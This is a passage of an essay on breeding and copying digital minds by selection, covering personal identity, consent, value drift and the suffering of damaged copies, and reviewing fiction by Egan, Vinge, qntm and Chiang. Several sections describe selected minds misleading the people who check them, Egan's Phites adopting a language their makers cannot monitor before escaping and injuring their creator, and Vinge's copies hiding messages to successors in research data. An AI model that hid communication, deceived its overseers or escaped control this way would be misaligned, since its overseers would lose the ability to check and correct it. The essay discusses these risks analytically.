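The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that questions like this give identity too much importance. He imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, he would have survived. When both work, he can't be both people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so he must be neither. But he denied that this is as bad as death, writing in a passage Kent quotes that "Two does not equal zero". He concluded that dividing is about as good as surviving, because what matters is psychological continuity,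 the chain of memories, intentions and traits that links a person to her later self, and both people have that link to him.

If Parfit is right, the mathematician needn't fear being copied. Deleting a copy is a harder case, because after a month the copy has memories that no other copy shares.

Kent warns that a future theory of consciousness might show that a person can have only one successor, even if several copies behave identically. Genetics changed the question of fatherhood in a similar way. Before anyone knew about DNA, people could reasonably have said that a child's father was simply the man who acted as its father and whom others treated as such. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about.

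Philosophers disagree about much simpler cases. The PhilPapers survey includes a question about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. According to the physicist Sean Carroll's *Who Are You?* (2009), 337 of the 931 philosophers surveyed in 2009 (36 per cent) leaned towards calling this survival, 290 (31 per cent) leaned towards calling it death, and the rest gave some other answer. In 2020, among philosophers at comparable departments, the share choosing survival was still about 36 per cent, while the share choosing death had risen to 34 per cent. In that year's full, broader sample, 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival. The 2020 survey also included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which 54 per cent considered death and 28 per cent survival.

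But an experimenter needs only one able, willing person rather than a majority, and most of the copies will start out with that person's opinion. Some supporters of self-modifying emulations have pointed out a drawback. Early scans will probably destroy the brain, so they will attract people who tolerate risk, and only people who aren't horrified by damaged copies of themselves will agree to the experiments. Those may be the wrong people to trust with a procedure that calls for caution.

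### Forgetting an afternoon and losing a year

Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the copies he calls spurs would last only a few hours. He expects emulations to see a spur's end as forgetting rather than death, since another copy with the same past carries on. Parfit made a similar comparison with sleeping pills that erase memory of the last half-hour before sleep. Patients under some sedatives talk to their doctors and remember none of it the next day, but hardly anyone thinks the person who talked has died.

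Competition would strengthen emulations' acceptance of ending spurs, the temporary copies they make to do a task. An emulation that saw each spur's end as a death would refuse to make any, and would lose work to emulations that didn't mind.

The comparison between deleting a copy and forgetting is much less reassuring for a selection programme. Tests of deep thinking may take months or years, and forgetting a year is far worse than forgetting an afternoon. The copies are also altered, so deleting one could end something that no other copy would carry on, such as a passion for music that the original never had.

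Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the opposing view, that such a copy loses its own future. It has an adult's mind and could live for a very long time, but it can expect to last only until a better version needs its hardware. People who think dying young is a great misfortune should think the same of the copy's death. If death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it prevents, the number of deaths matters too. A thousand variants that each live for a month live about 83 years in total, roughly one human lifetime, but with a thousand deaths instead of one. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a near-exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

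The experimenter could avoid part of the problem by saving each variant when its test ends. An emulation would need an estimated 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. Storing that much at $20 a terabyte would cost $60,000 to $100,000, less than running the emulation for a single day. A saved variant loses its future only if nobody ever restarts it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly suggest saving early AI systems, so that people could later compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety.

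### Selecting for docility

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* on Econlib, asks why employers wouldn't mainly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson often predicts how emulations would behave from how people usually behave. Caplan objects that this reasoning fails if employers copy only a tiny, very unusual group.

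Caplan also doubts that the copies would be treated well. Hanson argues that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that pain doesn't motivate skilled workers. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them. An emulation whose employer controls its hardware is in a similar position.

Docility would make a selection programme easier to run. Shulman's superorganisms need members who will sacrifice themselves, and docile copies would do so whether or not they accepted Parfit's view of personal identity. But docility might limit what the programme could achieve. A mathematician who never questions an instruction may not question the standard approach to a problem either, though many obedient people are clever.

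Docility also makes consent weaker evidence that a treatment is acceptable. If an experimenter searches through a million people for the one who will agree to anything, that person's agreement shows very little. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent isn't always enough, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also think it is wrong to create minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

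### How choosing for ability could change values

Selecting emulations only for intelligence may also change what they care about. Nobody understands brains well enough to say which connections affect intelligence and which affect values, so nobody knows how to alter one without risking the other. The supporters of self-modifying emulations who worried about reckless volunteers regard this as the main danger of the method.

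The formula for picking the best of *n* variants gives a rough idea of how fast values could move. Suppose the alterations affect how much a mind cares about other people. Take as one unit the typical spread of that concern among the variants in a single round. If concern for others has a correlation of *ρ* with the test score, the top scorer will on average differ from the other variants by

*ρ* × *a*(*n*) units

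For a thousand variants, *a*(*n*) is 3.24. If caring less about others helps very slightly on the test, so that *ρ* is −0.1, the template will lose about 0.3 units per round, or about 3 units in ten rounds and 32 in a hundred.

Values would drift even if they were unrelated to the score, because every winner brings some random change. Random changes partly cancel out, so after *k* rounds the total is typically about √*k* units, or about 3 after ten rounds and 10 after a hundred. Chance could therefore change values as much as a weak bias in the test during a short programme, but the bias would matter more in a long one. How much any of this would matter depends on the size of a unit, which nobody knows.

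Those supporters propose leaving a long time between rounds. The improved minds could use that time to work out how to change the procedure so that their values shift less in the next round. At five times human speed, they could have ten years to think while the experimenter waited two.

One weakness of this plan is that the minds looking for the drift have already drifted. A mind that has come to care less about other people may see nothing to correct. Snapshots help because the experimenter can restart the original mathematician and ask what she thinks of her successors. But the successors may be clever enough to mislead her, and each round of selection may make them better at it.

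Slow rounds also depend on everyone going slowly. A rival who skips the pauses will have better minds sooner, so the supporters conclude it would be safer if a single organisation controlled emulation or governments regulated it heavily. They still think starting from a human mind is probably safer than building an AI from scratch, since even a partly corrupted human mind might keep some decent values. But they also note that people can be malicious, which makes outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely.

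### The Mindless Outsourcers

Competition might eventually remove something more basic than kindness. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes a scenario called the Mindless Outsourcers, which begins with uploaded people making many copies of themselves. Advances in neuroscience then let them separate parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more.

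An upload who needs to do her accounts can then hire an excellent arithmetic module instead of doing them herself more slowly. Later she can hire modules for planning, writing and negotiating. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, but they can't compete with the modules, just as people who grow their own vegetables can't compete with farms. In the end the economy consists of specialised modules trading with one another, and perhaps none of them is conscious. The economy might produce astonishing technology that nobody is left to enjoy.

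Whether selection could remove consciousness from the copies depends on what consciousness does. If it helps a mind to think, selecting for good thinking will tend to preserve it. If it is a by-product of how human brains are organised, selection will favour a variant that does the same work without it on fewer chips, and no performance test would reveal the loss.

A reader of Caplan's review proposed deliberately removing an emulation's self-awareness while keeping its intellect, so that nobody would need to motivate it or fear it. Hanson answered on Econlib that "we don't know of a 'self-awareness' part of brains you can cut out" while leaving the rest working. That is a good reply for the first emulations, but it is less reassuring after a hundred rounds of selection for any saving in computing power, which might remove self-awareness without anyone knowing where it is.

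The scenario is mainly a warning about uncontrolled competition. Bostrom and Shulman argue more generally that unregulated evolution would let whatever reproduces best in the short run override the values of existing governments and voters. A single experimenter could refuse to use variants with missing parts, but would have to give up any gains they offered.

### The damaged variants

If nine in ten alterations do harm, which would fit Shulman's expectations, ten rounds of a thousand variants each will produce 9,000 damaged minds. Keeping the original snapshot safe does not help a variant that wakes up terrified and unable to follow a sentence.

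Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. No ethics committee would approve an operation expected to disable 900 of 1,000 healthy people in the hope of making one of them cleverer. On this principle, a committee that believed emulations were conscious would need a very good reason to approve the same operation on them.

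The mathematician may take risks with her own life, but her consent isn't enough to justify testing the variants, because she gives it before the copying and they suffer afterwards. She can't withdraw it on behalf of a variant that begs to stop, and some variants may be too damaged to understand when asked whether they want to continue. At the least, the experimenter would have to let each variant end its own test.

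She could also try to create variants that want to take part. Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether it is wrong in itself to design a mind's preferences so that it will agree, and give two reasons why this may be less objectionable for digital minds than for children. Programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. They may also be able to build a mind with no hidden desires that conflict with the designed ones. Neither reason applies well to a brain emulation, which starts with a particular person's preferences and has all the hidden conflicts of a human mind.

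Dropping bad variants early would reduce the suffering as well as save a great deal of money. If the experimenter stops 900 damaged variants after an hour each, they live for about five weeks in total, compared with about 75 years if she runs each one for a month. However, a variant that has lost its talent for mathematics could still be happy, and deleting it would deprive it of a good future, so she would need to test for distress separately from ability.

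Training copies in different ways, without altering their brains, would avoid most of the damage, but it would also leave out the part of Shulman's plan that could take a mind past the limits of the original brain.

Selecting among AI systems instead raises more doubt about whether there is anyone to harm. In the 2020 survey, 3 per cent of the philosophers who answered thought some AI systems of the time were conscious, but 39 per cent thought some future ones would be. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term systems are conscious to some degree.

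### Whether happy copies could make up for it

A defender of the programme might argue that it also creates many good lives. The best variants might enjoy their work, and an experimenter could give thousands of copies pleasant lives to outweigh the suffering of the damaged ones. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists reasons for and against expecting emulated workers to be happy. They wouldn't suffer physical injuries, and employers would probably choose people who like working, but it isn't clear that happy workers get more done.

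Many people would reject this defence even if the copies were happy. Shulman and Bostrom describe views on which we have no duty to create happy people but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. On some of these views, no number of happy copies would justify creating miserable ones, though on others good lives can offset bad ones.

Kent raises a different difficulty, which is that two identical lives may not be worth twice as much as one. He imagines that Alice and several other 21-year-olds are dying, and that there is just time to scan their brains. A programmer can then simulate one good life for each of *N* people, or exactly the same life for Alice *N* times. The second option is cheaper because it needs only one scan. Each simulation is isolated from the world and from the others, so no Alice ever knows that she has duplicates.

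If each life has value *V* and values add up, *N* runs of Alice's life and *N* different lives are both worth *NV*, and the programmer should choose whichever takes fewer resources. Kent finds that hard to accept and considers two alternatives. Under what he calls replication futility, *N* runs of Alice's life are worth no more than one. Under what he calls replication inferiority, they are worth less than *N* different lives. For example, if each run added half as much value as the one before, a billion runs of Alice's life would be worth less than 2*V*.

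One argument for futility assumes that experience depends only on how a system processes information, so the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. Someone could split every wire in a computer lengthwise and call the result two computers running side by side, but it would be odd if that doubled the experience. Bostrom and Shulman hold the opposite view, that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience.

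If a second identical run of a happy life adds nothing, by the same reasoning a second identical run of an agonising life should do no further harm. Yet many people who find Kent's examples persuasive would hesitate to start that second agonising run.

Selection works with copies that differ, but Kent argues that tiny differences can't matter much. If a second identical life adds nothing, one in which a patch of colour briefly looks slightly different can add very little. A thousand contented copies of the mathematician, living through much the same month, might therefore count for little more than one. The damaged variants would be much less alike, since alterations can go wrong in different ways. On Kent's alternatives, then, the happy copies would do little to make up for the damaged ones.

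### What would stop the programme and what would only make it wrong

The copies could stop a selection programme by refusing to take part, but an experimenter could probably avoid this by scanning somebody willing. Changes in the copies' values wouldn't stop the programme from producing cleverer minds, though they might make those minds useless or dangerous to whoever paid for them. That would limit what people could safely gain from selection, but not how intelligent the minds could become. If consciousness makes no difference to performance, losing it wouldn't limit ability either.

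The suffering of damaged variants, and the loss of their futures, bear only on whether the programme is permissible. They could still affect what happens if governments acted on them. Suppose the law gave every variant a right to go on living at normal speed. Ten rounds of a thousand would leave 10,000 minds to support, and at 20,000 chips each they would need

10,000 × 20,000 = 200 million chips

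or five times the world's stock at the end of 2026. A right to storage, or to a turn on shared hardware every few months, would cost far less.

Any such law would be hard to enforce, because someone could create, mistreat and delete a digital mind on a private computer without anyone else knowing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society would need something like child protection services for digital minds. A digital inspector could search the whole machine, report any crime and then, to protect the owner's privacy, discard its memories of everything else.

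## How fiction has imagined copied and selected minds

In Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008), the billionaire Daniel Cliff has bought sole control of an optical processor that is far faster than any other and costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. He wants to use it to breed conscious minds by selection, because he expects a war for supremacy among the first people to create superhuman intelligence and needs allies who can win it.

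### Breeding minds in a private world

Cliff first offers the job to Julie Dehghani, a leading AI researcher. She tells him that she is held back by a lack of insight, which a faster computer won't supply, and compares AI to a maze rather than a highway. Cliff answers that evolution got through the maze without any insight, and that he can do it faster with better-chosen tests. Chalmers makes much the same argument.

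She also objects to the suffering. Cliff asks whether she isn't grateful to exist, whatever her ancestors went through. She is, but she points out that nobody inflicted that suffering on purpose and that people couldn't have come into existence any other way. Neither would be true of Cliff's project. She goes home, and he hires Lucien Crace, who is best known for a website that finds scientific excuses for overeating.

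Egan's Phites look like crabs and live in Sapphire, a simulated world simple enough for evolution to run quickly. Their bodies are made of visible beads instead of cells, so Phites can open one another up, see how a rival's lungs work and rearrange their own beads to match. This lets useful inventions spread without a lucky mutation, which is the kind of shortcut that Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer might take.

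When two rival groups of Phites, a few thousand in all, show promise, Cliff keeps them and erases ten million others. After eighteen months the Phites can work out what others know, and by the end of the second year they are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees, but they don't develop language. Cliff and Crace try to make survival depend on planning and communication by destroying the main food crops and offering new food that is hard to get. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff tells himself that their suffering is shallow, like pulling a hand back from a flame.

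Then one group begins to talk. Cliff looks through an index of their conversations, finds a single entry under G, "Grief", and orders Crace to end death in Sapphire.

A selection programme could have a rule much like Cliff's, which permits killing until the subjects are conscious and forbids it afterwards. The rule works badly in the story because Cliff himself decides when the Phites have become conscious, and he has a reason to decide late, since he must then stop killing them. He also finally accepts a sign that only a creature with language could give, so the Phites may have been grieving long before they had a word for it.

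### How Cliff loses control

The computer has room for only so many Phites, so when Cliff ends death he has to stop births as well. Phites make a child by pooling spare beads and sculpting them together, and couples keep trying long after this has stopped working. Some kill themselves. Cliff also starts selecting ideas instead of individuals, using software that Crace calls the Thought Police. The software spreads ideas that Cliff finds useful and holds back others, including the Phites' laments for the children they can't have.

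The Phites surpass human intelligence only after Cliff has stopped breeding them. Encouraged by the Thought Police, they begin trying thousands of small changes to one another's brains. Shulman proposes similar trial and error, but his experimenter would judge each change by a test score. The Phites also know what each change feels like, and they develop an intuition for the work that they rarely put into words.

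The altered Phites adopt a dense new language that Crace can't follow, even though he can examine every bead in their brains. His team, with a dozen extra linguists, spends six months failing to translate it. Cliff had relied on reading the Phites' conversations to judge the programme, and its success means he no longer can. He keeps a minority of Phites unaltered so that the others will have to explain things in the old language. He also recruits an informer, whom he calls Primo. When Primo asks why he didn't wait for a computer big enough to hold everyone, Cliff says he had no choice, an excuse he has been making to himself since the first mass deletion.

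Dehghani had warned Cliff about this too. When he told her that he would select for happiness and gratitude, she replied that minds both superior to people and devoted to them might involve "a bit of a trade-off". Once the Phites can operate laboratory equipment in the real world, they catch up with human particle physics in a day. They then create a small universe and escape into it, taking Cliff's computers with them and leaving him with burns to 60 per cent of his body. In hospital he starts planning to get his own universe and thinks about who will do the work in it.

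It isn't clear that the Phites ever think anything that people couldn't. Crace suspects that humans may lack half the concepts in the new language. But he guesses that the Phites' physics was only forty or fifty years ahead of human physics when they left, and he resigns to become a particle physicist because he expects people to catch up. At full speed the Phites think millions of times faster than their makers, which could explain their entire lead. That would fit Egan's belief that a patient enough human could understand anything an alien could explain.

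### Copies who can't afford to think quickly

Egan had already written about evolved minds in *Permutation City* (1994). Maria Deluca, a programmer in the novel, spends her spare time and too much of her money on the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simple chemistry, where intelligent beings eventually evolve. Egan later wrote that his biggest regret about the novel was treating the evolution of intelligent life uncritically, since anyone who really did this would be responsible for immense suffering. In the first scene of *Crystal Nights*, published fourteen years after the novel, Dehghani raises the same objection.

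Most of the novel is about Copies, emulations of people. Paul Durham makes several Copies of himself for experiments, and the early ones end their own lives soon after they wake. Each Copy remembers agreeing to the experiments as Durham, but agreeing in advance is very different from waking up as the subject. This is a problem for any programme that relies on a volunteer's consent.

Egan also makes computing expensive. Copies buy it on a world market, where they compete with everyone else who needs it. Rich Copies have their own hardware, while poor ones slow down when the price rises and may lose touch with friends who can afford to think faster. Even the fastest Copies run about seventeen times slower than living people.

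Much of the excitement about copied minds assumes, as Hanson does, that they would think far faster than people. In Egan's *Permutation City*, they run 17 times slower. At that speed, a hundred rounds of selection, each testing the variants for a year of their own time, would take 1,700 years. An experimenter who wanted to run a thousand variants would also have to outbid weather forecasters and drug companies for computing, and her own demand would push up the price.

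### Workers who never reach their second day

Vernor Vinge's *The Cookie Monster*, a novella about restarted workers, first appeared in *Analog* in 2003 and won Hugo and Locus awards, according to its page on Worlds Without End. Its heroine, Dixie Mae Leigh, has just started in customer support at a huge technology company. The job seems to be her last chance at a career, and she is determined to answer every question well. Then she receives an insulting email containing a childhood secret and storms across the company's grounds to find out who sent it.

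She discovers that the date differs from building to building. A professor, Gerry Reich, scanned her and the others when they took a recruitment test and now runs them as software. Her team has a week of training and work before he resets it. A group of graduate students believe they have been hired for one day to mark exams. Another group spends a three-month summer analysing an hour of internet traffic, then repeats the work with a different hour.

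This is Shulman's method of reusing a mind in its best state, and Vinge shows why an employer would want it. Dixie Mae is keen and patient on her first day, but a colleague predicts that a customer will eventually infuriate her and she'll be fired. Reich never has to find out whether the colleague is right, because he runs her first day over and over.

Reich's most valuable worker is Rob Lusk, a gifted graduate student who is about to run out of time to finish his doctorate. In each run, Lusk and a colleague get a year to improve a quantum computer, starting from results that Lusk produced in earlier runs but that both men believe came from another laboratory. By the time Dixie Mae finds them, they are on their 1,237th year. Neither has become any cleverer, but the computer has advanced from barely running one person to running whole teams. The story therefore makes a good case for the view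 that copying adds only speed and numbers, while showing how much speed and numbers might achieve.

It also exposes a weakness in Reich's scheme. He wants each year's work to build on the last, so he has to pass information from one run to the next, but he also wants the workers to learn nothing about their situation. Lusk and his colleague hide a message to their successors in the research data and the key to it in the email to Dixie Mae, where Reich is unlikely to look. They improve the email with each run until it reliably makes her angry enough to go looking for them. The prisoners are also using variation and selection, since they vary the email and judge it by how angry it makes her.

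Vinge also considers whether copies could be merged. Reich has promised one worker, who spies on the rest, that his memories will return to his original body when the job ends. Two copies of a student, Ellen Garcia, work out that this must be a lie, because the difficulty of loading one mind into another grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Because the copies can't be merged, everything they learn in a run is lost unless they can write it down and smuggle it out. Hanson also doubts that minds could be merged, though his doubts are less specific.

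### The mind that everyone is allowed to use

The story *Lena* (2021), by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about a computer file. The file is a 2031 scan of the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate, and is the first brain scan that anyone can run successfully. Courts later rule that Acevedo has no right to control its use. The scan becomes the most copied brain image in the world, and its copies have lived an estimated total of more than 150 billion years.

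Other scanned people have better skills, but Acevedo's copies are free and co-operative. He was scanned before anyone knew what happened to scanned people, so he wakes up cheerful and curious about what he'll be asked to do. Most people scanned later know what happens, and they wake up in terror. Operators have found that he works best if they tell him it is 2033. If they give an earlier date, he becomes suspicious because his surroundings look too advanced, and if they give a much later one, he asks too many questions.

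Selection occurs throughout the story but doesn't produce a better mind. Employers choose the scans that are cheapest to run and least likely to object, much as Caplan fears would happen in Hanson's economy. The copies don't build on one another's work over the 150 billion years, because each starts from the same morning in 2031. Lusk has far less time but accomplishes more, because somebody passes on his results.

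The snapshot also goes out of date. Acevedo's skills become less useful as the world changes, and even his language grows old-fashioned. Shulman's operator could avoid this by letting a copy catch up on the news and then taking a new snapshot. But that copy would learn what had happened to all the other copies, and would lose the innocence that made him so co-operative.

Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, compares the scan with language models and image generators. The comparison works best for practical details, such as the fact that a language model's training also stops at a certain date, so its users have to tell it what has happened since. The comparison works less well for the story's horror, which depends on knowing that Acevedo is a person.

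qntm thinks readers have concentrated on the wrong thing. In a follow-up essay he insisted that the story isn't about uploading. Employers already want labour without having to think about the people who do it, and many such people already work unseen and with few rights. Readers don't need an imaginary technology to find that disturbing. *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), an online discussion of the essay, includes a reader's remark that an earlier discussion of *Lena* on the same site had hardly touched on the present day. The essay is persuasive about what the story means, but the story can still be useful to people who are interested in uploading. It is hard to find a more believable account of how a scan made for research might end up as a standard office tool.

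### A childhood that nobody can hurry

In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company creates digital animals called digients and sells them as pets. They start out like infants and learn by living with people. The company fails, most owners lose interest, and a few keep raising their digients for years while the virtual world they live in becomes obsolete.

Some enthusiasts try to save time by running digients at high speed with nobody to look after them, hoping they'll build a civilisation, but the digients turn feral. Near the end, Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper who has spent most of her adult life raising a digient called Jax, concludes that experience is "algorithmically incompressible". She thinks the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce.

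If she's right, selection could be extremely slow. If every variant needed a twenty-year upbringing by human carers before anyone could tell how well it had turned out, ten rounds would take two hundred years. Raising more variants at once or using faster computers wouldn't shorten that.

Shulman could reply that his variants needn't start as infants, because an experimenter could alter an adult emulation and keep the effects of its upbringing. In Chiang's novella, a copy of a well-raised digient is itself well raised. Carers could also be emulations, running as fast as the children. Alvarado's conclusion therefore applies mainly to designs so new that no existing adult mind could be adapted to them. It may be too strong even for those. Language models have acquired a good deal of common sense in a few months of training, though they acquired it from what millions of people had already learned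 and written down.

Chiang has criticised this kind of fiction himself. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, the writer Sam J. Miller recalls a talk Chiang gave at the 2012 Clarion writers' workshop about flaws in the science behind the Singularity, the popular idea that fast computers will soon transform human life. Miller says Chiang also pointed out how lazily many writers use the idea.

### What stories can and can't show

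Egan could have written a version of *Crystal Nights* in which the Phites starved for a thousand years and never spoke. Their success in the story is therefore not evidence about whether selection would work on real digital minds. The same is true of Lusk's discoveries and Alvarado's twenty years.

Counting the stories in which the copies rebel is a poor way to estimate the risk of rebellion, because a programme whose subjects were well treated and did as they had agreed would make a dull story. Readers also know what to expect. Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a collection of responses to *Crystal Nights*, quotes a reviewer who couldn't help cheering for the Phites and who wrote that "We've all read “Frankenstein,” and we know what happens to unethical creator figures."

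Stories are better at showing that two parts of a plan conflict. Cliff wants minds that surpass his own but also wants to check what they are thinking. Reich wants his workers to build on their past results without finding out that they have a past. Readers can see these conflicts whether or not they believe in pocket universes or quantum computers that hold ten thousand people. Someone designing a real selection programme would have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next, and Vinge's novella offers a good reason to ask what else the copies could send by the same route.
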